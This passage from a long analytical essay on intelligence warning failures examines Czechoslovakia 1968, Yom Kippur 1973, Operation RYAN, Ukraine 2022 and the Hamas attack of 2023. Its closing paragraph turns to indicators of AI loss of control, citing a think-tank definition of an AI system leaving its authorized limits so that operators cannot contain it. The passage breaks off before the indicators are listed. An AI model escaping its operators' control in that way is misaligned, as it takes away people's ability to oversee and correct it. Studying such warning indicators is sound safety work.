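American intelligence missed the call-up of reservists for the units that moved in May. It learned of the larger call-up in July mostly because Moscow announced it. It identified some Soviet units in the invasion force only afterward.

The largest known gap was in Poland. When Soviet troops began crossing the border in the last days of July, most of the information came from tourists and other travelers. Within two or three days, about half a dozen of them had reported heavy traffic at several crossings. Western observers then located two assembly areas, north and south of Warsaw, but could not enter them. Grabo writes that Poland turned out to hold 11 or 12 Soviet divisions instead of the usual two. In early August, even the warning analysts, whom their colleagues considered alarmist, would hardly have believed that number.

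A congressional committee led by Otis Pike later found that American intelligence had lost track of a Soviet formation in northern Poland for the first two weeks of August. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, had been unhappy about the lapse.

Part of the delay came from how analysts counted troops. Specialists in order of battle, the study of which military units exist and where they are, normally recorded a unit's move only after identifying the unit and confirming that it had left its base. This rule prevented errors in quiet times, but in a crisis the map could show no buildup while trains full of soldiers crossed a border. Warning analysts treated the movements they could see as a sample and assumed that more troops were moving than anyone had identified. Grabo wanted senior officials to hear both views, because the order-of-battle specialists had sometimes been able to block reports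 of unidentified troops.

She finds that intelligence usually underestimates a buildup, which supports her preference for the warning analysts' approach. But analysts using that approach can count the same troops twice if several travelers see one division on different roads. An estimate with a range, such as "at least four divisions and possibly ten," would have warned officials without hiding the uncertainty.

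A reconnaissance satellite was in orbit before the invasion, but it returned its film in a capsule that the United States recovered only afterward. According to the CIA overview, the photographs showed Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses, which distinguished them from identical Czechoslovak vehicles, and airfields packed with aircraft. An exercise could have explained the crowded airfields, but the crosses were a much stronger sign that Soviet troops expected to operate among the Czechoslovak army.

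### A disputed verdict

The CIA overview judges the performance favorably. It says that "ample, precise, and accurate strategic warning" had arrived all summer and that the agency never withdrew it. It emphasizes an early August report by CIA military analysts that the Soviet high command had made enough preparations to intervene "if that is deemed necessary by the political leadership." It also emphasizes that when Helms and two colleagues heard on 20 August that the Soviet leaders had been called back to Moscow, they connected this with the military alert and concluded that an invasion was probably coming.

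Helms took the warning to President Lyndon Johnson that day. Johnson replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." He knew, as Helms did not, that the United States and the Soviet Union planned to announce arms control talks on 21 August. His explanation was reasonable but wrong. A few hours later Helms was back at the White House for an emergency meeting about the invasion.

NATO's Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body, was harsher, finding that no evaluation had predicted the invasion. A review of American intelligence drafted in November 1968, also in the CIA collection, praised the reporting on military preparations. But it acknowledged that intelligence could not report when Soviet leaders were making their decision, or when the troops received their orders or began to move.

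These judgments are compatible because they answer different questions. The analysts reported that the Soviet Union could invade and might, but not that it probably would. According to the CIA's own overview, most American analysts expected Soviet restraint. An official who read the early August memorandum would have learned that the army was ready and that an invasion depended on a political choice, which the memorandum did not forecast.

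This is the conditional wording that Grabo warned against, and it can lead officials to expect notice of the decision itself. In 1968 her colleagues seemed to be waiting for clearer evidence, which was unlikely to come. After the talks in early August, their reports emphasized the danger less, although the forces stayed in position and grew stronger.

The main defense of the analysts is that Soviet leaders may not have decided to invade until a few days beforehand. The CIA overview dates the decision to 18 August, and Grabo mentions final decisions on 16 and 17 August. But she also thinks the military evidence alone is consistent with an invasion that planners had always scheduled for 20 August. Even if the decision came late, analysts could have estimated how likely the leaders were to choose force if Dubček did not reverse his reforms. They knew that Moscow badly wanted to restore control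 and that several other methods had failed.

Analysts would have found it much harder to predict the date. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with a planned starting date, in which about 44 percent started late and 5 percent early. She therefore advises analysts to concentrate on whether an attack is probable. The forces' failure to invade in early August 1968 was weak evidence that they would not invade later.

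"From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night", an article in the *Cryptologic Almanac*, a history series of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, answers "yes and no" to whether 1968 was an intelligence failure. An NSA officer working in the White House Situation Room and the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, were both convinced that an invasion was near, but they lacked the information to predict the date. The article also repeats a scholar's claim that the warning system the Defense Intelligence Agency later developed would almost certainly have produced a warning by 19 August. That claim is difficult to test because the system's designers already knew what had happened in 1968.

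The article quotes Angelo Codevilla, who thought the intercepted conversations were relevant but too numerous for analysts to find a pattern. This differs from Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, in which irrelevant reports hid the important ones. In 1968, even an analyst who had removed every irrelevant report would still have had to decide whether the remaining evidence pointed to an invasion or to a very serious threat of one.

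### Can a buildup reveal intent?

Grabo's answer is that it often can. An extraordinary military buildup, she argues, is often the most important and valid sign of intent, because states rarely pay for one unless they expect to use it. Her claim is about probability and does not treat every buildup as proof. She suggests five questions for judging whether an attack is likely:

1. Are the leaders committed to the objective?
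2. Could military action achieve it, at least in part?
3. Do they have enough force, or are they assembling it?
4. Have the other reasonable options run out?
5. Is the risk tolerable to them?

Grabo answers yes to all five questions for Czechoslovakia in 1968, but gives a firm yes only to the first for the Soviet dispute with China in 1969. The Soviet buildup on the Chinese border had also taken years and showed little urgency, whereas the preparations against Czechoslovakia were hurried. The questions work less well for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, because Moscow took a risk that American analysts thought it would avoid.

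Her clearest supporting case is the Soviet attack on Manchuria in 1945. The Japanese army watched Soviet forces gather near Manchuria from December 1944 and correctly judged that they would attack. By July it expected them to be ready to attack at any time after 1 August. The attack came on the night of 8 August, and the Japanese had no immediate warning of the hour.

Before Pearl Harbor, the visible Japanese buildup correctly indicated an offensive in Southeast Asia, but it drew attention away from Hawaii. The carrier force that attacked Hawaii already existed and needed no national mobilization. A buildup is therefore a better guide to a large land invasion than to a raid by forces that are always near readiness.

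Some buildups also end without an attack. In December 1980, Soviet forces prepared around Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule. The United States warned publicly that they might intervene, but they did not. Grabo's explanation for such cases, which she applied to the American preparations against Cuba in 1962, was that a state may fully intend to attack unless it gets what it wants, and then call off the attack because the threat has worked. This distinction is sensible, but it makes her claim hard to test, because few buildups could count against it if every canceled attack is treated as genuinely intended.

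A proper test would compare how often such buildups occur before attacks with how often they occur when no attack follows. Grabo provides many examples of the first kind and only a few of the second, so her cases cannot give a reliable likelihood ratio. They do support the narrower conclusion that troops near a border are moderate evidence of an invasion, and much stronger evidence when the state also pays for supplies, reserves and transport that a bluff would not need.

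### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine provides a later comparison. From the autumn of 2021, Russia assembled forces around Ukraine while denying that it planned to invade. By mid-February 2022, American officials estimated their number at up to 190,000. Russian troops also entered Belarus for a joint exercise that was supposed to end on 20 February. They stayed, as Soviet troops had stayed in Czechoslovakia after the June exercise, and on 24 February some of them advanced on Kyiv.

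American and British agencies had warned for months that an invasion was likely. In late January, American officials told reporters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. As in 1968, medical and supply preparations were more informative than the number of tanks. On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, which went further than the analysts of 1968 had gone.

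Several allies saw much the same buildup but disagreed with the Americans. France's highest-ranking officer, General Thierry Burkhard, admitted to *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right about the invasion. French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have an enormous cost and Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had publicly questioned the more alarming warnings, partly because he feared panic and economic damage.

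The French were largely right about how much Russia would lose by invading, but they wrongly assumed that Putin shared their estimate. Grabo's fifth question is whether the risk is tolerable to the adversary's leaders, who may be badly misinformed about their own army. Many American officials judged Russia's intention correctly but overestimated its capability, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

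Ukraine only partly supports Grabo's claim. American and British agencies reportedly had intelligence about Russian plans as well as troop positions, so their success does not show how well the buildup alone revealed Putin's intention. But the allies' mistake shows that people can explain away a very large buildup if they consider an attack irrational.

### Degrees of success

Success or failure is too simple a verdict for any of these cases. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging warnings by degree on three dimensions: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time (analytical), whether the warning reached the right people (process), and how receptive those people were (political). Ikani applies the scheme to warnings about COVID-19 in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 American election and the 2014 annexation of Crimea.

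Under this scheme, the warning of war before Pearl Harbor was fairly good, but the warning of where it would begin was very poor. The process was weak because important messages never reached Hawaii. Leaders there responded to the 27 November warning but prepared for the wrong danger.

In 1968 the analysts understood Soviet capability well but did not decide whether the Soviets intended to use it. The warning process worked on 20 August, when Helms warned President Johnson in person, but Johnson was not persuaded. In 2022 the American and British analysis of Russian intentions was excellent, and their governments shared it widely. Other governments responded differently from one another, partly because many Europeans remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

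The scheme makes it easier to see what an agency needs to fix. Better satellites would not have changed how Johnson interpreted the Moscow meeting. General Short could not have used a message he was never sent, even if he had been more receptive. Ikani acknowledges that a simple verdict makes it easier to assign responsibility and recommend changes. An agency could also misuse a graded assessment by emphasizing the dimension on which it did best, as the CIA overview arguably does when it praises the reporting of Soviet capability.

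The value of a warning also depends on what its recipients can do with it. With a few hours' notice, the defenders at Pearl Harbor could have had fighters in the air and crews at their guns. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia posed no military threat to NATO, and Grabo thought no Western military response was necessary or even desirable. An accurate forecast would mainly have spared NATO governments some alarm and given them time to prepare a political response.

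## Yom Kippur and Operation RYAN, a missed attack and a false alarm

At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Egyptian troops began crossing the Suez Canal and Syrian tanks attacked on the Golan Heights, a plateau Israel had captured in 1967. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and Israel had begun a large call-up of reservists, who made up most of its army, only that morning. Israel eventually gained the advantage on both fronts, but it lost more than 2,600 soldiers.

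A decade later the Soviet Union made nearly the opposite mistake. In Operation RYAN, its intelligence officers looked for and reported signs of a Western nuclear attack that nobody was planning.

### The Israeli assumption

Israeli military intelligence, which was responsible for judging the risk of war, relied on a theory that Israelis later called the "concept." Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) describes it as the main reason for the failure. The concept had two premises:

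1. Egypt would not go to war until it could attack Israel's air bases and keep the Israeli air force out of the battle. This would take long-range bombers or missiles that Egypt did not yet have in sufficient numbers.
2. Syria would not start a major war without Egypt.

It followed that neither country would attack soon. The first premise had once been well founded, since secret Egyptian documents showed that Egypt's leaders thought this way at the start of the 1970s. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. The Egyptians planned to seize a strip of land across the canal and stay within range of their anti-aircraft missiles, so they had less need of long-range bombers.

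The second premise was correct, as Syria did wait for Egypt. But it meant that an analyst who was wrongly sure that Egypt would stay at peace could dismiss the warning signs from both countries, however many tanks Syria moved forward.

Two other beliefs made the concept seem safe. Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) describes one of them, a theory that the borders Israel had held since 1967 were so secure that any attack would fail, and that this would deter the Arab states from trying. The other was that military intelligence could give at least 48 hours' notice of an attack, as its head, Major General Eli Zeira, had promised. Even a minister who doubted the concept could therefore put off an expensive mobilization.

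### The alert of May 1973

In the spring of 1973 Egypt moved forces toward the canal, and secret sources reported that Sadat would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less confident and put the army on higher alert at considerable expense. No attack came, and the alert ended in August. Zeira seemed to have been right, which made him harder to contradict in October.

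American analysts understood Sadat better in May than in the autumn. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes a CIA estimate from that month that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains." Sadat might hope a war would force the great powers to impose a settlement. He might also create such an atmosphere of crisis that backing down would seem more dangerous to him than fighting. State Department analysts went further that spring and concluded that, if diplomacy failed, the Arab states would probably attack in the autumn for political reasons.

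### How analysts explained each sign

In September and early October, Israeli analysts found an innocent explanation for each new sign.

| Sign in 1973 | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| Syria masses about 850 tanks near the Golan Heights, compared with about 250 in May. | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing about a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September. |
| 25 September: King Hussein of Jordan tells Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces are in position to attack. | Syria would not fight without Egypt, and Egypt was not ready. |
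| 1 October: Egypt begins a large exercise along the canal. | Egypt held maneuvers every autumn. |
| 1 and 3 October: Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, writes that the exercise may be cover for an attack. | His superior thought the exercise was genuine and did not pass on the reports. |
| 4–5 October: Soviet aircraft begin evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. | Moscow had quarreled with its allies or feared an Israeli attack. |
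| 5 October: Air photographs show an unprecedented concentration of Egyptian guns and bridging equipment at the canal. | Egypt's leaders still considered their forces too weak for war, so the probability of an attack was low. |

Hussein delivered his warning in person. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, he flew by helicopter to a secret guesthouse near Tel Aviv, although Jordan and Israel were officially at war.

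Egypt deliberately encouraged the belief that it was only holding an exercise. It had repeatedly called up and released reservists during the year, so another call-up attracted less attention. Penney cites an American intelligence report from mid-September that described the Syrian movements as war preparations disguised as training, and mentioned a joint operation for which Egyptian and Syrian forces would move under the same pretext. A report of 29 September described a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometer front, including the tasks of individual divisions and some brigades.

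Each innocent explanation was plausible, but together they required Syria to be afraid, Egypt to be training on an unusual scale and the Soviet Union to be evacuating families for some unrelated reason, all in the same week. A joint attack would have explained all the evidence. The analysts did not properly compare the two accounts because they had already ruled out an attack. In Bayesian terms, they had set its prior probability so close to zero that the new evidence could hardly raise it.

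The clearest warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president and a secret source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In London, late on 5 October, he told the head of the Mossad that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The message reached Israel before dawn, but it gave the time of the attack as sunset, about four hours after the actual start. Meir approved a large call-up of reservists that morning but refused Elazar's request for an air strike on Syria, partly because she feared losing American support if Israel fired first. Most of the reservists had not reached the front when the attack began.

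Marwan had also warned of an attack in the spring, which made him easier to doubt. Zeira later claimed that Marwan was a double agent working for Egypt, which the Mossad rejects. Marwan gave the wrong hour for the attack, but this is weak evidence of deception, since Egypt and Syria had agreed on 2 p.m. only a few days before.

### The Agranat Commission

Israel appointed a five-member commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court. In April 1974 the commission found that military intelligence had received enough evidence to warn of war but had held too stubbornly to the concept. It recommended removing Zeira, Elazar and several other officers. It cleared Meir and her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility, but public anger continued and Meir resigned within days.

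The commission also thought military intelligence had too much control over the national estimate. It recommended separate research offices in the Mossad and the foreign ministry, so the government would hear more than one opinion. Military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing views.

*A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, published in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, disputes the commission's focus on Zeira and his chief of research, Aryeh Shalev. It accuses one commissioner, Yigael Yadin, of treating Meir leniently because he wanted to join her cabinet. That motive is hard to prove, but Meir had heard Hussein's warning herself, so she did not depend entirely on Zeira for information. But Shalev told her that the risk was low and reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May, and overruling him would have taken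 unusual confidence.

### The American failure

On 4 October 1973 the United States Intelligence Board's *Combined Watch Report* judged major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future," although the Syrian buildup had slightly increased the risk of localized fighting. An official NSA history later stated that this conclusion would "haunt" American intelligence like no other since Pearl Harbor, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*.

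The Watch Committee (1973) met in special session at 9 a.m. Washington time on 6 October, about an hour after the attack began, and found "no hard evidence" of a major coordinated offensive. Its members thought that each side had probably reacted to threats it saw in the other's movements until fighting broke out, and that the hasty departure of Soviet personnel had increased the tension. The same explanation, which is sensible in most crises, had made the Syrian buildup look defensive before the attack, and the committee still preferred it after the war had started.

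American analysts relied heavily on Israel's own judgment of whether it was in danger. The president's daily brief for 5 October, which the Egyptian news service Enterprise quotes, described the Egyptian exercises as larger and more realistic than earlier ones, "but the Israelis are not nervous." A week later Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told reporters that he had asked American and Israeli intelligence for their assessments three times before the war. In the transcript published as Past Daily's *Henry Kissinger gives a news conference*, he says that their view was unanimous. But the Americans had partly copied the Israeli judgment, so the agreement was weaker evidence than two independent assessments would have been.

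Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, reports that NSA specialists had concluded by September that Egypt would attack, partly from changes in how the Egyptian army protected its communications. NSA sent out about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most analysts could read. Two days before the attack, it took the unusual step of sending someone to brief the CIA, but the CIA's analysts did not believe the young officer it chose. Keeley thinks a senior delegation might have been a better choice. His evidence that NSA was certain comes largely from the agency's own histories, and most of the original reports remain secret.

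The intelligence agencies completed a post-mortem in December 1973. Its investigators had read everything published on the subject since May and thousands of individual reports, and interviewed scores of officials. They described the evidence as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate," though not conclusive, and the agencies' conclusions as "starkly" wrong. Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, an article by an official who helped run these reviews, summarizes the faulty reasoning they found:

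1. An Arab attack would end in a disastrous defeat.
2. Any rational leader could see this.
3. The Arab leaders were rational.
4. Therefore they would not attack.

The first premise was doubtful even in military terms. Two American agencies had flatly stated in a joint study in July 1973 that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force. But the larger mistake was to assume that a rational leader fights only to win on the battlefield. Sadat was willing to accept a military defeat if the war brought a better political settlement, as the CIA had recognized in an estimate that May.

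Shryock calls the disappearance of that insight the biggest mystery of the affair, and the post-mortem's investigators did not fully explain it. He thinks previous false alarms had made the analysts more skeptical of warnings, and that Israel's calm had reinforced their view. The investigators recommended better communication, a single situation report during crises and a system for alerting officials. Shryock notes that only one of their proposals, a regular hearing for devil's advocates, directly addressed the analysts' preconceptions.

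### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. He had no evidence that NATO intended one. But the United States planned to station new missiles in Europe, and Andropov believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Soviet leaders would have almost no time to respond after a launch, so they wanted to detect the preparations. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack."

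In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out how much blood the blood banks held, where civil defense shelters were and what church leaders were doing. They had to report on some subjects at least once every two weeks.

By 1984 the list had grown into a long catalogue, which survives in East German archives. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes these entries:

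- Many official cars are parked at the White House.
- Officials unexpectedly leave receptions, dinners or balls at the same time.
- Political leaders and their families return early from vacation.
- The National Archives receives instructions to protect the most important government documents.
- Ground crews load nuclear weapons onto aircraft that are not normally on alert.
- Missile submarines leave port in a hurry.

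The last two would have been strong evidence of an attack, but the cars and the abandoned dinners would fit almost any emergency, including a domestic one. Like the American lists, the catalogue mixed specific military steps with vague political ones.

The more serious fault was how Moscow used the list. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described the process as a vicious circle. Headquarters ordered officers to report alarming signs, and they did so even when they thought the signs meant nothing. Moscow was then "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more," in a passage that Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote in *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

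Such reports are very weak evidence. An officer who must send something every two weeks will find busy offices and unusual parking whether or not an attack is coming, so the likelihood ratio of the report is close to 1. If ten stations follow the same orders, headquarters may mistake their reports for ten independent confirmations. Junior officers also had little reason to tell their superiors that the search was pointless.

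East Germany's security service, the Stasi, joined the program in earnest only in 1985. By May 1986 the catalogue contained 292 indicators, and the Stasi scored its own performance by how many it could watch. It reported that it could cover 226 of them, or 77 percent, though to varying degrees. This score did not show how well the indicators distinguished an attack from an exercise, and a service could raise it by covering more indicators even if they were uninformative.

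The KGB also hoped to process the results by computer. Gordievsky described a large model at the Soviet defense ministry that scored and weighted military, economic and psychological factors. Markus Wolf, head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, doubted that Soviet computer projects would work. In August 1984 he wrote that the services must constantly check whether events really amounted to a crisis. His KGB counterpart, Lev Shapkin, worried about being deceived by the indicators and wanted to revise them. Yet the program, with hundreds of KGB officers assigned to it, continued into 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

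### The dispute over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In the scenario, Soviet forces had attacked Western Europe and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The exercise and the larger maneuvers before it would have matched several RYAN indicators. American aircraft had flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, some participants wore protective suits, and the headquarters tried a new format for nuclear messages.

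Gordievsky reported that on 8 or 9 November Moscow warned its European stations of an alert at American bases and suggested that a countdown to nuclear attack might have begun. There was no such alert. At about the same time, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw some Warsaw Pact forces increase their readiness but advised against raising American readiness in response.

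American intelligence officials disagreed about how serious this had been. A May 1984 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent war. Perroots's protest led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, to review the evidence. In February 1990 the board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." The National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research organization that obtained the review after a 12-year effort, presented it as proof that the war scare was real. The board was more cautious, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

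Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that no such brush with war took place. His main points are these:

- The claim that Moscow feared an imminent attack rests largely on Gordievsky, whose several published accounts are versions of one man's recollection. None of the documents he smuggled out connects RYAN with Able Archer.
- RYAN was still little more than a research project in November 1983.
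- Soviet officials hardly mention the exercise in their memoirs. They describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous moment of the period.
- Historians who have used the archives of former communist states are generally the most skeptical, while the more alarming accounts rely on Western records of what Soviet leaders supposedly thought.

The National Security Archive (2018) later published Soviet evidence for the opposing view. In November 1983 the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. A Soviet military journal repeated the point in February 1984. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit went on combat alert during the exercise and that senior commanders followed it closely. But Ustinov was writing in a newspaper while the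 Soviet Union was campaigning against the new American missiles, so he had a motive to exaggerate.

In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The two sides interpret this conversation differently. Miles treats it as evidence that Andropov understood American restraint. The Archive quotes Andropov more fully, and he adds, "Maybe I am wrong."

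Miles argues persuasively that nobody has shown that Soviet leaders believed an attack was imminent, and the National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. His case is weaker against the more modest claim that Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack in general and put some forces on alert as a precaution. The most important KGB and military records for November 1983 are still closed. RYAN produced false reports of danger, but nobody has proved that these ever led to a false alarm at the top of the Soviet government.

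### Setting the threshold

In 1973, analysts demanded too much evidence before they would warn of the Yom Kippur War. During Operation RYAN in the early 1980s, the KGB asked for reports based on very little evidence. Every warning service has to set a threshold, which is the amount of evidence it requires before it warns.

Suppose an intelligence service follows 1,000 crises, 20 of which end in an attack, and counts the serious indications it sees in each crisis. All the numbers here are invented.

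| Serious indications seen | Crises that end in an attack | Crises that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4 | 780 |
| 2 or 3 | 6 | 150 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 50 |

If the service warns only when it sees four indications, it catches half of the attacks. Lowering the threshold to two catches six more attacks but adds 150 false alarms.

| Policy | Attacks caught | Misses | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
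|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at four indications | 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Warn at two indications | 16 | 4 | 200 | 7% |
| Warn at four, with better evidence | 18 | 2 | 25 | 42% |

The first two policies use the same evidence, so the service can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. Under the third, the service has found a new source, perhaps one that can tell whether troops at an exercise have received live ammunition. With that source, more real attacks and fewer exercises reach four indications. Only this kind of improvement reduces both errors. Even then, most warnings are wrong, because attacks are rare.

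The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Lowering it from four indications to two prevents six misses but adds 150 false alarms, or 25 for each miss prevented. The change is worthwhile if a miss does more than 25 times as much damage as a false alarm. Israel in 1973 had reason to set a low threshold, because a false alarm meant the cost of calling up reservists and some risk of provoking its neighbors, while a miss could kill thousands of people. For the Soviet Union in 1983, a false alarm that leaders believed might have led them to strike first and start the war they feared.

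A government can also set a lower threshold for collecting more evidence than for mobilizing, as Patton's plan to hold extra reconnaissance in reserve implied. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt that might have settled the question in early October. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, Zeira refused to switch them on for most of that week because he feared Egypt would discover them, and he let his superiors think they were working. If so, Zeira applied a high threshold to a step meant mainly to get better evidence.

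### The cry-wolf effect

A more sensitive warning system could leave a country less safe, because people's response to a warning depends on the warnings they have already received. With the lower threshold in the example, they would receive about 12 false alarms for every correct warning. If they then ignored half of all warnings, they would respond to only eight attacks, fewer than the ten that the stricter service caught.

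In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, canceled it and then announced another. They generally reacted less strongly to the second threat. The volunteers had much less at stake than a prime minister, but the alert of May 1973 seems to have had a similar effect on Israeli officials.

Analysts can reasonably pay somewhat less attention to a warning sign that keeps recurring. If Egypt holds the same exercise every autumn and never attacks, the exercise becomes weaker evidence of war. But an adversary that knows this can repeat an alarming action until its victim stops reacting, as Egypt did with its call-ups. Analysts can guard against this by looking for differences from the earlier cases. In October 1973, Syria had more than three times as many tanks near the Golan as during the false alarm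 in May, and Soviet families were leaving.

Abundant evidence can also make analysts more doubtful. Grabo points out that they may wonder why an enemy preparing a surprise attack would make its preparations so obvious. Such suspicion is sometimes justified, but it can lead analysts to treat even the strongest evidence of an attack as a sign that none is coming.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

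A correct warning may prevent the event it predicts. If Israel mobilizes, Egypt may see that it has lost the chance of surprise and call off the attack. Israeli officials, having paid for a mobilization and seen no war, could easily record the warning as a false alarm and trust the next one less.

May 1973 may have been such a case. Sadat later gave conflicting accounts of that spring. In his memoirs he said that he had never meant to attack then and had only wanted Israel to spend money on an alert, but elsewhere he said that he had postponed the war because of a coming meeting between American and Soviet leaders. In neither account did the Israeli alert stop him. But if the second is true, Zeira's prediction came true only because Sadat had changed his plans. Officials who trusted Zeira more after May did so because of a result that his analysis may not have explained.

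It is difficult to measure how good a warning service is. Grabo observes that analysts can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Misses are usually obvious and lead to inquiries, but some of the best warnings look like mistakes because the defender's response prevented the attack. Analysts can also use this argument to excuse any false alarm. To check such a claim, investigators need evidence from the other side, such as an order to attack that leaders canceled after they learned of the defender's response.

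A warning can also lead to precautions that frighten the adversary. Ynet's *CIA documents reveal immediate lead-up to Yom Kippur War* reports that in October 1973 American and Israeli analysts feared Syria's defensive deployments might provoke an Israeli response and grow into a war that nobody wanted. The fear was reasonable, but it gave Israel another reason not to mobilize. Perroots faced the same problem in 1983, when a higher American alert might have seemed to confirm Soviet suspicions.

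### Are such failures inevitable?

The American political scientist Richard Betts gave the best-known pessimistic answer in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978), arguing that no reform could eliminate intelligence failures.

Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, and leaders have to decide before it becomes clear. When the facts allow several interpretations, people fall back on what they already believe. They can't avoid this, because nobody could make sense of thousands of reports without some prior theory. The theory that misled analysts in one crisis may have served them well in many others. Betts also thought that the most crucial mistakes usually came from the leaders who used intelligence, and only sometimes from the people who collected or analyzed it.

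He then examined the usual remedies and found that each had a cost:

- Assuming the worst would reduce surprise but produce expensive false alarms, which would make leaders less responsive and might provoke the adversary.
- Hearing several competing agencies would give leaders more views, but might confuse them or let them choose the one they liked.
- An official devil's advocate would soon become a ritual that colleagues could ignore, because everyone would know that the advocate was paid to disagree.
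- Special procedures adopted after a disaster would decay in the quiet years that followed.

Betts thought that reform could bring modest improvements, but that governments should also prepare to survive surprise, for example by keeping forces that do not depend on warning.

Bar-Joseph argues that Israel had unusually good information in 1973 and that particular people, above all Zeira, kept it from having its proper effect. If so, that failure was avoidable. Betts could accept this, since he claims only that some failures will occur over the years. But the word "inevitable" is misleading if officials use it to avoid responsibility for a particular failure.

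A second reply is that better intelligence can make warning more accurate. Betts wrote about evidence that was mostly ambiguous, but a government sometimes obtains an adversary's plans, as the United States did before the Battle of Midway. In the numerical example, better evidence reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. But adversaries learn too. Sadat told only a small circle the date of the attack, and even Marwan gave the wrong hour.

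Ikani offers a third reply by treating success as a matter of degree. Surprise can be partial, and a warning may reduce the damage without preventing the attack. Marwan's message came too late for a proper defense, but it allowed reservists to reach the front hours earlier. Even if Betts is right that surprise will never disappear, governments can still make it less frequent and less damaging, which is consistent with his own advice to prepare for it.

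### October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and one day after the Yom Kippur attack, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israelis had been discussing the failure of 1973 for weeks because of the anniversary. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit circulated a letter warning that the error could recur, according to a paper by Shmuel Bar for the National Institute for Public Policy (2024).

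The Israeli army published the findings of its own inquiry in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, released a summary of its findings a week later. Both organizations were investigating themselves and lacked the independence of the Agranat Commission, but they described a familiar pattern. Officials had assumed that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm to a major war. They expected rockets or small raids and did not think Hamas could send thousands of fighters across the border.

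Israeli intelligence had obtained versions of the Hamas attack plan years before, as American intelligence had obtained the Syrian plan in 1973. Analysts treated the Hamas plan as an ambition that the group could not carry out. The night before the assault, officers noticed several unusual signs, including Israeli SIM cards being activated in phones in Gaza. Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking, and other signs suggested a normal night. Senior officers discussed the reports in the early hours but did not put the border forces on full alert.

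Every Israeli intelligence officer therefore still knew that their predecessors had trusted a false assumption in 1973, and the unit for arguing against prevailing views still existed. But officers did not recognize their own false assumption, which concerned a different enemy and seemed well supported by recent experience. This is close to what Betts predicted about reforms after a disaster.

The night of 6 October 2023 also partly supports his critics. The Shin Bet sent a small team south, which might have been useful against a raid by a few fighters. A general alert at the border posts until morning would have done little harm if nothing had happened, and ordering one did not require anyone to be convinced that a war was coming.

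## What an indicator list for covert AI agent programs would contain

No government or research group appears to have published an indicator list for covert AI agent programs. The closest work comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which applied the Cold War method to the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the result. They keep the distinction between indicators and indications and propose seven indicators:

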